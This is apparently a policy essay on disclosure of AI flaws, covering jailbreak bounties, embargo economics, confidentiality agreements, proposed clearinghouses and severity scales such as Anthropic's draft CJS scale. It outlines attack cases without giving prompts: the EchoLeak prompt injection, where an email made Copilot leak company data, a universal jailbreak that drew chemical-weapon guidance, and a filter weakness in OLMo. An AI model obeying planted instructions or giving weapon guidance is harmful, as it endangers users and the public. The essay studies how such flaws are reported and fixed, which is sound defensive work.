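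Companies that pay for AI flaws mostly use their existing prices. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than they did for most of those flaws, and four paid less. No company offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional flaw.

Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the flaws did too little harm, seven said the behaviour was normal for a model, five said the flaws were hard to reproduce, and two said they could not patch them. OpenAI, for example, wrote that such flaws are not separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly.

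Google states in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. The first point makes sense for most software, where a bug that harms only the person who triggers it is seldom urgent, but less sense for jailbreaks, which mostly harm people outside the session.

Google also argues that a bounty is the wrong tool because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can already block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiment by Peng and colleagues supports them, since training on one example of each attack strategy made unseen variants succeed less than a fifteenth as often. A report can be worth buying if it makes jailbreaks much rarer, even though Google is right that no quick fix will eliminate them. A stronger argument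 against a bounty would be that Google's own staff and software can find equally useful examples for less money.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in the matter, because Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks. They write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite way to report jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the technique that produced it. Users get no confirmation that anyone has read the complaint.

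Barton-Cooper's experience suggests that when a bounty excludes jailbreaks, nobody may deal with them. In October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, using the address its bounty rules give for reporting problems with its models. He included partly blacked-out evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but he had no way to know. A company could at least acknowledge and investigate such reports without paying for them.

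### What an unclaimed reward shows

Anthropic's experience with its constitutional classifiers shows that a bounty nobody won may prove little about a model's safety, though developers like to cite such bounties as evidence of it.

In 2024 Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of the classifiers, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. According to Sharma and colleagues, 183 people took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None found a universal jailbreak that got as much detail as an unprotected model would give on most of the questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

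In February 2025 Anthropic put a later system online for a week and let anyone attack it. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 conversations and about 3,700 hours of work. Four people got through all eight questions. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two combined several jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

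The results do not show that the prototype was much stronger than the system people beat, because the prototype could easily have survived by luck. Suppose both systems were equally hard to break, and testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then e^(-3,000/3,700), or about 44%.

In the later tests, nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours. By the same calculation, a system no stronger than the one people beat in February 2025 would have about a 63% chance of lasting that long. The rate is also very uncertain because it comes from a single success. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from one universal jailbreak per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours.

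Those 1,700 hours included 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, their failure would put the success rate below about 3/198,000, or 1 in 66,000, with 95% confidence. But the testers made nearly two attempts a minute, so many of them must have been slight variations on earlier ones or generated by software. If the attempts amounted to only 500 different ideas, the upper limit would be 3/500, or 0.6% per idea. At that rate, an attacker would need about 115 new ideas for an even chance of success.

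Real attackers also differ from the people who enter a bounty. Some experts stay out because they will not sign a confidentiality agreement, and a criminal who already has a working jailbreak may prefer to keep it. A criminal may also need only one answer, whereas a bounty usually requires eight or ten. But a bounty can also make a system look weaker than it is, because the developer lets participants fail thousands of times without closing their accounts.

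An unclaimed reward is also weaker evidence of security when the reward is small. At an assumed $100 an hour, a $15,000 prize pays for 150 hours of work. Anthropic's testers together spent 20 times as long, so most were presumably working for reasons other than money. Even in the programme that people beat, the rewards came to only about $15 per hour worked. A criminal group that expects to make $1 million from a jailbreak could pay for 10,000 hours at $100 an hour, far more than anyone spent in these programmes.

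A developer would learn more about whether its system is getting stronger by reporting bounty results over time than from a single unclaimed prize, which gives little indication either way. It could keep the questions and rewards the same, invite a similar group of experts each year and record the hours they spend per universal jailbreak. A rise from 100 hours to 5,000 would be good evidence that jailbreaks were becoming harder to find.

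### Paying for evidence of systematic failure

Most of these programmes pay for a successful attack. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, organisers instead tried paying for evidence about how a model fails in general. They chose OLMo, an open-weight model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and combined it with a safety filter called WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event.

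The organisers wrote a document describing what the system was for and how well it worked, and deliberately included claims that the system could not meet. Participants had to show that one of these claims was false. A panel then judged whether each failure mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the document. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

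The panel wanted systematic evidence because one harmful answer shows very little about how often a model fails. The same answer could come from a model that fails half the time or once in 10,000 attempts. A participant who tests 100 similar requests and finds that 40 get past the filter gives the developer a failure rate to measure again after a fix. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide their unsuccessful attempts.

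Many participants found this frustrating. They were used to security work, where one demonstration proves that a flaw exists, but the panel sent most reports back at the first stage. During the first day, the panel therefore began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a wider failure. Participants responded with large numbers of single jailbreaks. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required evidence of a general failure.

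Paying for examples of a distributional flaw creates a predictable problem. If each successful prompt earns $50 and a participant has a technique that works on thousands of requests, the developer could spend its whole budget on a single weakness. A software company avoids this by paying once for each faulty piece of code, but an AI developer has to decide which prompts count as the same flaw or pay for a description of the whole technique.

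The small rewards did help some people learn what the panel wanted. One security engineer began by earning $50 rewards for single jailbreaks and was annoyed when the panel changed the rules. After several discussions with the panel, the engineer showed wider failures and earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would not have persisted without the early payments. They recommend keeping small rewards for single examples but limiting how many a person can earn.

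Judging the reports took a lot of work, and McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small scientific review. If the panel spent an average of half an hour on each of the 200 reports, at an assumed $100 an hour, its time cost $10,000, more than the rewards. The panel also had to decide whether an answer was really harmful, which could depend on the user's intentions or a particular country's laws. Some reports required lawyers or people who could tell whether a chemical formula was dangerous. A company whose model answers questions on any subject would need many kinds of expert.

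The panel found a problem in its own set-up while processing the reports. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking it. OLMo could still answer the request, so jailbreaks worked more often than the organisers had expected. A programmer could fix this by making the refusal automatic.

Some of the changes that followed were to OLMo's documentation. A participant with a policy research background showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it false, although the documentation implied that it was suitable for this. The panel changed the documentation to say that people should not use OLMo for legal advice. This warned careful users, but the model would still give the same advice to anyone who asked.

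## Coordinated disclosure when no complete fix exists

After a finder reports a flaw to the developer for a reward, someone still has to decide who else should learn about it and when. For software, finders and developers usually use coordinated disclosure, with an embargo that gives the developer time to write a patch. No patch removes a jailbreak completely, so it is much less clear what the finder should wait for.

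### The economics of a deadline

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long an embargo should last. In their model, a software maker chooses when to release a patch, users lose money to attacks, attackers may find the flaw themselves or read about it, and a planner, such as CERT/CC, sets the date of publication. A quick patch costs the maker more than a slow one, and the maker bears only part of its users' losses, so without outside pressure it takes longer than would be best for everyone. The planner can get a patch sooner by threatening to publish the flaw.

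A simplified version with invented numbers makes the threat easier to follow. Suppose a patch finished on day t costs the maker $1.6 million ÷ t, so finishing by day 40 costs $40,000 and finishing by day 80 costs $20,000. While the flaw is secret, attackers who have found it on their own cost users $1,000 a day. The maker bears a share λ of those losses, here a quarter, because some customers leave. With no deadline, it minimises

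1,600,000/t + λ × 1,000 × t,

which gives t = √(1,600/λ), or 80 days. If the maker bore all the losses (λ = 1), it would finish in 40.

Suppose the planner promises to publish on day 40, after which attacks will cost users $10,000 a day until the patch arrives. Finishing a day late would cost the maker $2,500 in its share of the losses and save it only about $1,000 on the patch, so it finishes on day 40. The total cost of the patch and the attacks falls from $100,000 to $80,000. But a very short deadline raises the total cost. If the planner publishes on day 10, the maker still takes until about day 25, because finishing sooner would add more to the cost of the patch than it would save the maker in losses. Attackers then have 15 days to exploit the published flaw before the patch arrives, which brings the total to about $226,000.

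*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that publishing a flaw makes the software maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a maker has a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, the average wait is 100 days, and an effect of that size would cut it to about 40.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted the study's raw figures for 2001 to 2003 and found the opposite pattern, with published flaws going unpatched for longer than flaws only the maker knew about. This could easily happen even if publication speeds up patching, because finders may keep the most dangerous flaws private and makers may hurry to fix those. The estimate by Arora and colleagues tries to adjust for severity and other differences between the flaws, so its reliability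 depends on how well it does this. The data behind it are also more than twenty years old.

### Applying the model to jailbreaks

A deadline works as it does in the model only if a fix ends the losses, publication harms the maker, and users who hear about the flaw can act on it.

Publishing a jailbreak technique continues to do harm after the developer fixes it, because some attempts still succeed. Software users may take weeks to install a patch, but those who install it are safe from that flaw. A disclosure deadline may also encourage a poor fix. A developer with three days left can lower a classifier's threshold, which meets the deadline but blocks more harmless requests. However, Arora, Telang and Xu found that a longer embargo does not always produce a better software patch.

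Publication also puts less commercial pressure on an AI developer than on a software vendor, because most victims of a jailbreak are not the developer's customers. If the developer in the example bore 1% of the losses instead of a quarter, it would take 400 days with no deadline. The threat of publication would shorten that time, but the developer would still miss any deadline shorter than about 126 days.

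Reputation and government can create pressure that customers do not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic has an open reporting channel for computer security jailbreaks but a closed programme for biology, and they attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension of Fable 5, not to the size of the risks. That is only one case, and the pressure came from a report that reached US officials privately. The pressure may also have been misdirected. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved, said Amazon's findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

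People endangered by a jailbreak can do little to protect themselves when they learn of it. Companies that read about Log4j could block suspicious traffic or switch off the faulty feature, but someone at risk of an AI-assisted attack has no equivalent feature to disable. A warning could still help some defenders. CNAS suggests that if a jailbreak gives many more people help with cyberattacks, the government could strengthen the systems they are likely to target. Defenders would need to know what the jailbreak makes the model do, but not the prompt itself.

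Prompt injection is closer to ordinary software vulnerabilities than jailbreaks are, because users can protect themselves while they wait for the developer. A business that learns its email assistant is vulnerable can disconnect it from private files until the developer has improved it. Arora, Telang and Xu found that such temporary protections strengthen the case for a short embargo, but can also raise the total harm. A bank with a security team may disconnect its assistant within hours, while a small shop that missed the notice remains exposed to attackers who read it.

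Readers also learn less from a published jailbreak than from a published software vulnerability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that users of a hosted model often cannot tell which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it. A programmer can keep an old copy of Log4j and confirm both that the flaw existed and that the patch removed it. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak after the developer has changed the model, readers cannot check either side's account of what happened.

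### When it pays to say nothing

Another assumption of the model is that finders report flaws and makers intend to fix them. Vasek and Castellucci collect cases in *Strategically Holding Back Bugs and Patches* (2025) where a finder had good reason not to report a flaw or a maker had good reason not to fix one.

People who find software flaws may have little incentive to report them. Reporting can involve forms, a confidentiality agreement and a long exchange of emails, for less than their normal hourly pay, whereas a post on social media brings attention at once. Professional testers may also keep a flaw private so they can use it on their next client. Jailbreakers have the same incentives. A tester whom developers hire to attack each new model benefits from a technique that keeps working, and would lose that benefit by reporting the technique.

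Finders also hold back details when they do not trust the maker. Castellucci publicly demonstrated an attack on BitFi, a device for storing cryptocurrency. The company responded with personal attacks, and Castellucci never disclosed how the exploit worked. Castellucci thought the device's design was fundamentally flawed and wanted people to stop buying it, a goal that did not require a fix. Demonstrating a failure without revealing the method could be useful for AI systems too. If an assistant can't be made safe enough for a particular job, its customers mainly need to know that it fails so they can stop using it for that job.

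Developers have their own reasons to leave some flaws unfixed. Browser makers know of an obscure way to track users that would be awkward to remove, and they have proposed to monitor it and act only if someone starts using it. Developers of hosted models can do this more easily because they can see the requests. Suppose that each month a fix for a minor jailbreak would prevent $5,000 of harm but block 20,000 harmless requests, costing users $1 each. The developer would do better to leave the jailbreak open and watch for people using it.

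Publication can force a fix that was not worth making. Muddy Waters, an investment firm, profited from a flaw in pacemakers by betting that the maker's share price would fall and then publicising the flaw. The patch carried a 1% risk of disabling the device. Vasek and Castellucci think that the maker might never have patched the flaw after a private report, and that the publicity may have strained the medical system unnecessarily. A developer under pressure over a harmless but embarrassing jailbreak could make a similar mistake, and its users would face more false positives.

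### Confidentiality without an end date

A software embargo normally lasts a few months, during which the finder may tell others who are affected. AI developers' agreements are much stricter. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons, and both require participants to sign confidentiality agreements with no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms, which forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". OpenAI's terms cover every prompt, answer, finding and message.

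In Arora, Telang and Xu's terms, this is an embargo in which the planner has given up the threat to publish. The maker in the example would go back to taking 80 days instead of 40, or 400 days if it bore only 1% of the losses. Developers can argue that a chemical weapons jailbreak is far more dangerous to publish than most software flaws. That justifies keeping the prompts secret, but it doesn't justify forbidding a researcher to tell a government that the jailbreak exists, or to say a year later that the developer took six months to respond.

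A researcher who refuses to sign, or whom the developer rejects, has no safe way to report such a jailbreak. Looking for jailbreaks breaks the developer's usage rules. Many companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who report security flaws in good faith, but the promise may not apply to jailbreaks, because many programmes exclude them. Piao and colleagues found that 44% of AI companies have a reporting policy that doesn't mention AI flaws, so a researcher can't tell from the policy whether a report would be welcome.

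Industry contacts help only a little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and do not promise to act.

Fear of lawsuits may also keep developers quiet. In 2024 legal scholars warned that a company's own records of a risk could later help victims prove negligence, so a developer may be safer if it never acknowledges a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by AI. OpenAI later retreated from this position. The testimony is good evidence that the company worries about liability, but it does not show that any developer has ignored a report for that reason, since an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

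Anthropic's channel for computer security jailbreaks suggests that all of these restrictions are avoidable. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers in the meantime.

### One technique, several developers

Permission to tell other developers matters because jailbreaks often work on several companies' models. The Inception jailbreak worked on eight services, and the other technique in CERT/CC's notice worked on seven. After a UK government team discovered a universal jailbreak, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, described such findings as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

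In 2008, after Dan Kaminsky discovered a flaw in the internet's address system, the makers of the affected software worked on patches in secret and released them together. In a post about recent flaws in the programming language PHP, Moussouris calls this the first disclosure to involve many companies. This kind of agreement becomes more fragile with each company that joins. If eight developers each have a 5% chance of leaking the secret, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them will. If each has a 90% chance of finishing a fix within 30 days, there is only a 43% chance that all eight will.

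AI developers have not always responded, even when a researcher contacted all of them. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told several companies that one kind of attack worked on their language systems. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem then.

Today, researchers who find a flaw usually have to coordinate its disclosure themselves. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Nine of the systems allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the paper did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

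Confidentiality agreements can make coordinated disclosure harder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that under OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty terms, it is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. The developers have agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders can't judge how well this agreement works, because nobody publishes how often the members use it.

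### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues proposed replacing coordinated vulnerability disclosure with what they call Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They assume that everyone expects a model to make mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, but a report describing an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. For most flaws, the finder would therefore need statistical evidence of a wider failure, unless a single failure was serious enough to report on its own.

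The scheme has four parts. The developer documents what the model is for and what it should not do, so people can judge whether a behaviour is a flaw. The documented scope then expands to include common uses the developer did not foresee. An independent panel settles disputes, and software helps check and reproduce reports. The DEF CON event with OLMo worked on similar principles, and it showed that judging reports takes a lot of labour.

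If a flaw is defined as a departure from the documentation, a developer can have fewer flaws by promising less. For example, a company that never claimed its model would refuse questions about poisons could dismiss any jailbreak that got answers to them. Expanding the scope to include uses as they become common addresses this loophole, but someone independent of the developer would have to decide when a use had become common enough to count.

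In 2025, Longpre and another group of colleagues made a broader proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build that shared system. A researcher answers a few questions about the type of flaw, and the software asks only for relevant details. Only six fields are required. The researcher can keep the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 people from 32 organisations. Researchers wanted a short form, while those receiving the reports wanted more detail. Developers, for instance, need to know which version of a model failed and whether the researcher reached it through a website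 or another company's product.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the tool came out in July 2026 and can send reports into CERT/CC's coordination process. It makes reporting to eight developers about as easy as reporting to one, which should help with techniques that work on many models. But it cannot make a developer reply, and it does not change the confidentiality terms of any bounty program.

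Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse with more authority. It would accept reports all year, check the identity of each reporter, and grade the jailbreaks by a common standard. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish and would pay them a reward from a fund that the developers contribute to. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took, figures that hardly exist today.

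Until a clearinghouse exists, they ask developers to narrow their confidentiality agreements. Researchers would have to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a reasonable period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. Secrecy would still give the public most of its protection, but would do little to protect developers' reputations. The clearinghouse is harder to achieve because developers would be funding a body that publishes unflattering figures about them.

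CNAS proposes giving a similar job to the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA) would take in new jailbreaks, reproduce them and their variants, test them on other companies' models and decide what to make public. They would also meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Depending on the danger, the government could then ask for a fix, limit access to verified users or, at most, have the model withdrawn.

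CNAS's main argument for a standing process is the dispute over Fable 5. In late June 2026, two weeks after the government imposed its export controls, Anthropic still described the evidence against its model as only verbal, while the administration relied on what it called a highly credible partner. A written report with findings both sides could reproduce would have narrowed that disagreement. But a government process has drawbacks as a route to publication. Intelligence agencies exploit flaws as well as fix them, so a researcher who gives a jailbreak to the NSA may doubt that the public will ever hear of it. A developer in another country may not want to report to the NSA at all.

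A US executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the Treasury and other agencies to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that choose to take part, to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks.

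Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, report that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse began on 14 July and see it as a response to how quickly new models find flaws. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle was already taking in vulnerabilities and would reduce duplicated searching. That would help with the software that connects models to files and accounts, where a programmer can correct the faulty code. To handle jailbreaks as well, Gold Eagle would need experts who can judge dangerous answers about biology or chemistry, and a rule for closing a case when no patch exists.

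The same order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It calls for agencies to measure what those models can do in cyberattacks, but not to test how well the safeguards prevent such use.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre, explored how to adapt software vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that the two bodies thought the new bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic could help reduce the risk of safeguard bypasses.

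### The case for keeping a jailbreak secret

Publishing a jailbreak before the developer has acted is usually worse than publishing a software flaw at the same stage, because a reader may only have to copy the prompt and the people at risk cannot protect themselves. Under Rescorla's formula, a flaw should be published if criminals are likely enough to find it themselves, but the formula assumes that publication leads to a fix. If the developer can do nothing about a jailbreak, publication helps criminals who would never have found it and does not stop those who would have.

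A jailbreak is also easier to keep secret when the model is hosted, because the developer does not have to release a patch that attackers could study. The finder can stay silent after the fix without leaving any user unprotected.

In July 2026 a researcher known as Pliny, who had made his name by publishing jailbreaks, withheld a technique that he called nearly unfixable. If he was right, coordinated disclosure could not have worked as usual, because no embargo would have given developers enough time. Nobody can check such a claim while the technique is secret, and jailbreakers gain prestige from finding something that no company can stop. Still, withholding it from the public was the cautious choice, because he could publish it later if he was wrong but could not take it back once it was published.

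Researchers can tell developers about a technique without making it public. A developer that can't stop a jailbreak may still recognise people using it and close their accounts, restrict the most dangerous abilities to verified customers, or hold back its next model. It also needs to know about the technique in case someone less scrupulous finds it. If other people would independently find the technique within a month, keeping it secret protects the public for only that month, which the developer should spend preparing.

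### What an embargo should wait for

For a jailbreak, the end of an embargo has to depend on how much harm publication would still do after the fix. Let d be the daily damage if everyone knows the technique and the developer has done nothing, s the daily damage while it is secret, and r the share of successful attempts that the fix stops. After the fix, publication adds

(1 − r) × (d − s)

to the damage each day. Publishing makes sense once this is smaller than the daily benefit of publication, for instance from other developers defending their own models. A complete software fix makes r equal to 1, and the added damage is zero once everyone has installed it.

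With the earlier figures of $10,000 and $1,000 a day, publishing adds $4,500 a day in harm if the fix stops half the attempts, and $90 if it stops 99%. If publication is worth $200 a day, r, the share of attempts the fix stops, has to be at least 97.8% for that benefit to cover the added harm.

The result depends on which attacks the developer counts. The best defence that Peng and colleagues tested cut the success rate of known jailbreak strategies 240-fold, but cut the rate for unseen variants only 15-fold. With those reductions, publication would add about $38 a day if attackers used only the original technique and $600 if they used variants. Anyone who reads about a technique can vary it, so the developer should base the embargo on the figure for variants.

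Nobody knows d or s accurately, so the developer could instead compare the technique with an attacker's other options. After the fix, the developer could give skilled testers a full description of the technique and measure how long they take to make it work again. If they take ten hours, and a similar team starting from nothing finds a different universal jailbreak in seven, publication helps skilled attackers very little. The technique should stay secret if the testers need only ten minutes. The developer would have to repeat the test with amateurs, who might never find a jailbreak of their own and so gain much more from reading about one.

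Anyone setting an embargo also has to consider the other developers whose models are affected. Publication shouldn't wait for open-weight models, because their developers cannot fix the copies that people already have. It usually adds little to the danger from those models anyway, since people can remove their safety training cheaply. Waiting for every hosted model to be fixed would let the slowest company hold up publication indefinitely, so a coordinator would need the power to publish once most of the exposed users were protected.

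If a jailbreak stayed secret until its fix passed a test, a developer whose fixes kept failing would never face publication, and the pressure that Arora, Telang and Xu relied on would disappear. A coordinator could avoid this by setting different publication dates for different information. Soon after confirming a jailbreak, it could announce that the jailbreak exists, which kinds of request it unlocks and how often it works. Developers already publish some of this information. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed when it launched Fable 5 that the UK AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

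A general description of the method could be published once the fix had passed the tests, and the exact prompts could stay secret for longer. Even a general description needs care, because it can be enough for someone to reconstruct the attack. Vasek and Castellucci recount that colleagues of Castellucci overheard a man in a bar boasting that he would sell a flaw in Apple's software to British intelligence for half a million. Castellucci built a working attack from what they passed on and sent the details to Apple anonymously.

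After a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, the coordinator could publish the technique's success rate again, whether or not the developer had finished. Reporting that the technique still works in 30% of attempts would embarrass the developer and warn its business customers without telling attackers how to use it. The coordinator would have to measure the rate itself, because the developer would have an incentive to choose an easy test.

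## Identifiers, severity scores and vulnerability databases

A coordinator that published a jailbreak's success rate twice, 90 days apart, would have to show that both figures were for the same jailbreak and explain how dangerous it was. For software, CVE numbers identify the flaw and CVSS scores rate its severity.

### What a CVE entry assumes

The CVE programme began in 1999, when different security products had different names for the same flaw. Hundreds of organisations now issue CVE numbers, including many software makers that number the flaws in their own products. An entry names a product, the versions that contain the flaw and usually the version that fixes it. A customer's scanning software can compare these entries with the programs installed on each machine and list the programs that need a patch.

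Under the programme's counting rule, two flaws get separate numbers if a programmer could fix one without fixing the other. This works because a software patch normally either removes an error or leaves it in place. But suppose an AI developer trains a classifier on jailbreak A, and the success rate falls from 50% to 1% for A and from 50% to 5% for jailbreak B. The training has mostly fixed B too, so the rule doesn't settle whether A and B are one flaw or two.

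A taxonomy from MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, sorts single-message attacks by how they manipulate the model and assigns each attack to exactly one class. Two databases that applied it consistently could at least group their entries the same way. But attacks in the same class may need different fixes, so a database would also have to record how much each fix reduced the success of the other attacks.

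The rules that the CVE programme adopted in 2024 define a vulnerability by its effects, so a flaw in an AI product can qualify like any other, provided it harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. A prompt injection that leaks someone's email clearly does this, but a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent does not affect the developer's data or systems. Such a jailbreak arguably still breaks the developer's security policy, which the definition also mentions, but the developer itself often decides whether it does.

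### EchoLeak and VU#425163

In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, better known as EchoLeak. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security had found that a stranger's email could make Copilot send out private company data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 and said that no customers had been affected.

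EchoLeak was a prompt injection, so it relied on the model's tendency to obey text written by strangers. Its CVE entry named a Microsoft product, which Microsoft could fix without removing that tendency because the data could get out only through a discrete flaw in the software around the model. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A CVE number usually means that people need to install a patch, but this one was only a record that the flaw had existed.

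"Fixed" here means that Microsoft closed one way for data to leave Copilot. Copilot may still obey instructions in emails. Another way out would be a new flaw and could get its own CVE number. A customer who counted Copilot's CVE entries would learn how many such routes researchers had found, but very little about how often a planted instruction works.

CERT/CC had published a much broader notice, VU#425163, in March 2020. The number comes from CERT/CC's own series and is not a CVE. The notice covers all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. An attacker who can influence such a model's input can make the model misclassify it. CERT/CC attributed the flaw to the algorithm itself and knew of no practical way to remove it, so it recommended layered defences and training on examples of attacks.

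That notice doesn't fit the usual fields. The affected product is most of modern machine learning, every version is affected and no fixed version exists. The warning was correct, but a company that runs a spam filter can't tell from it whether the filter fails one time in ten or one in a million, or whether last month's retraining helped.

Software security keeps a separate catalogue for classes of mistake, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which has had an entry for prompt injection since 2024. VU#425163 would fit better there. A CWE entry helps programmers recognise a type of mistake, and nobody expects it to record a fix. A jailbreak needs an entry broader than one for an individual vulnerability, so that it covers variants, but narrower than a CWE entry, so that someone can test whether the jailbreak still works.

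### Databases of AI flaws

The AI Incident Database, opened in 2020, collects events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, mostly from press reports. Researchers can use such records to see which failures hurt people, as Piao and colleagues did when they compared incidents with companies' reporting policies. The entries are much less useful to developers who want to reproduce a flaw, and they leave out any jailbreak that has not yet led to a reported incident.

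The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is closer to CVE. Each entry describes a failure of a particular model or system and classifies it under security, ethics or performance. 0DIN, the Mozilla programme that buys flaws in other companies' models, publishes some of the jailbreaks it has bought and lists the models they affected, so its collection reflects what it is willing to pay for. FLARE-AI makes it easier to send reports to such databases, but none of them plays the role that CVE does for software, where customers' scanners depend on the entries every day.

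Developers may keep better records privately. They agreed in March 2025 to share information, including about jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. This could help a developer defend against an attack first found on a rival's model, but it doesn't help a customer choose between the two.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The first two of its four axes describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a practical problem.

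| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Work of expert quality, or a large saving of an expert's time | Nothing beyond the tools attackers already have |
| Breadth | Works for many targets and kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works within a try or two, without special skill | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public, or very easy to find | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

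The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The scorer may not lower the calculated level but may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

The factors in expected harm multiply, so a jailbreak that does twice as much damage per use and gets three times as much use does six times the harm. Adding the scores still works if each point multiplies the expected harm by a fixed number. If every point doubled it, a jailbreak with eight points would be 16 times as harmful as one with four. Anthropic probably intends something like this, since it calls the scale logarithmic in spirit.

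It also stops scoring and assigns CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero, even if everybody knows the technique and can use it without effort. This makes sense for the same reason, since multiplying anything by zero gives zero, whereas a sum would still give a public but useless jailbreak several points.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

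### How the baseline moves

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, the usual name for the Log4j flaw. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Jailbreaking a model to find the same flaw today gives no capability gain, because every scanner detects it, so the severity level drops to CJS-0 even though the model does the same thing.

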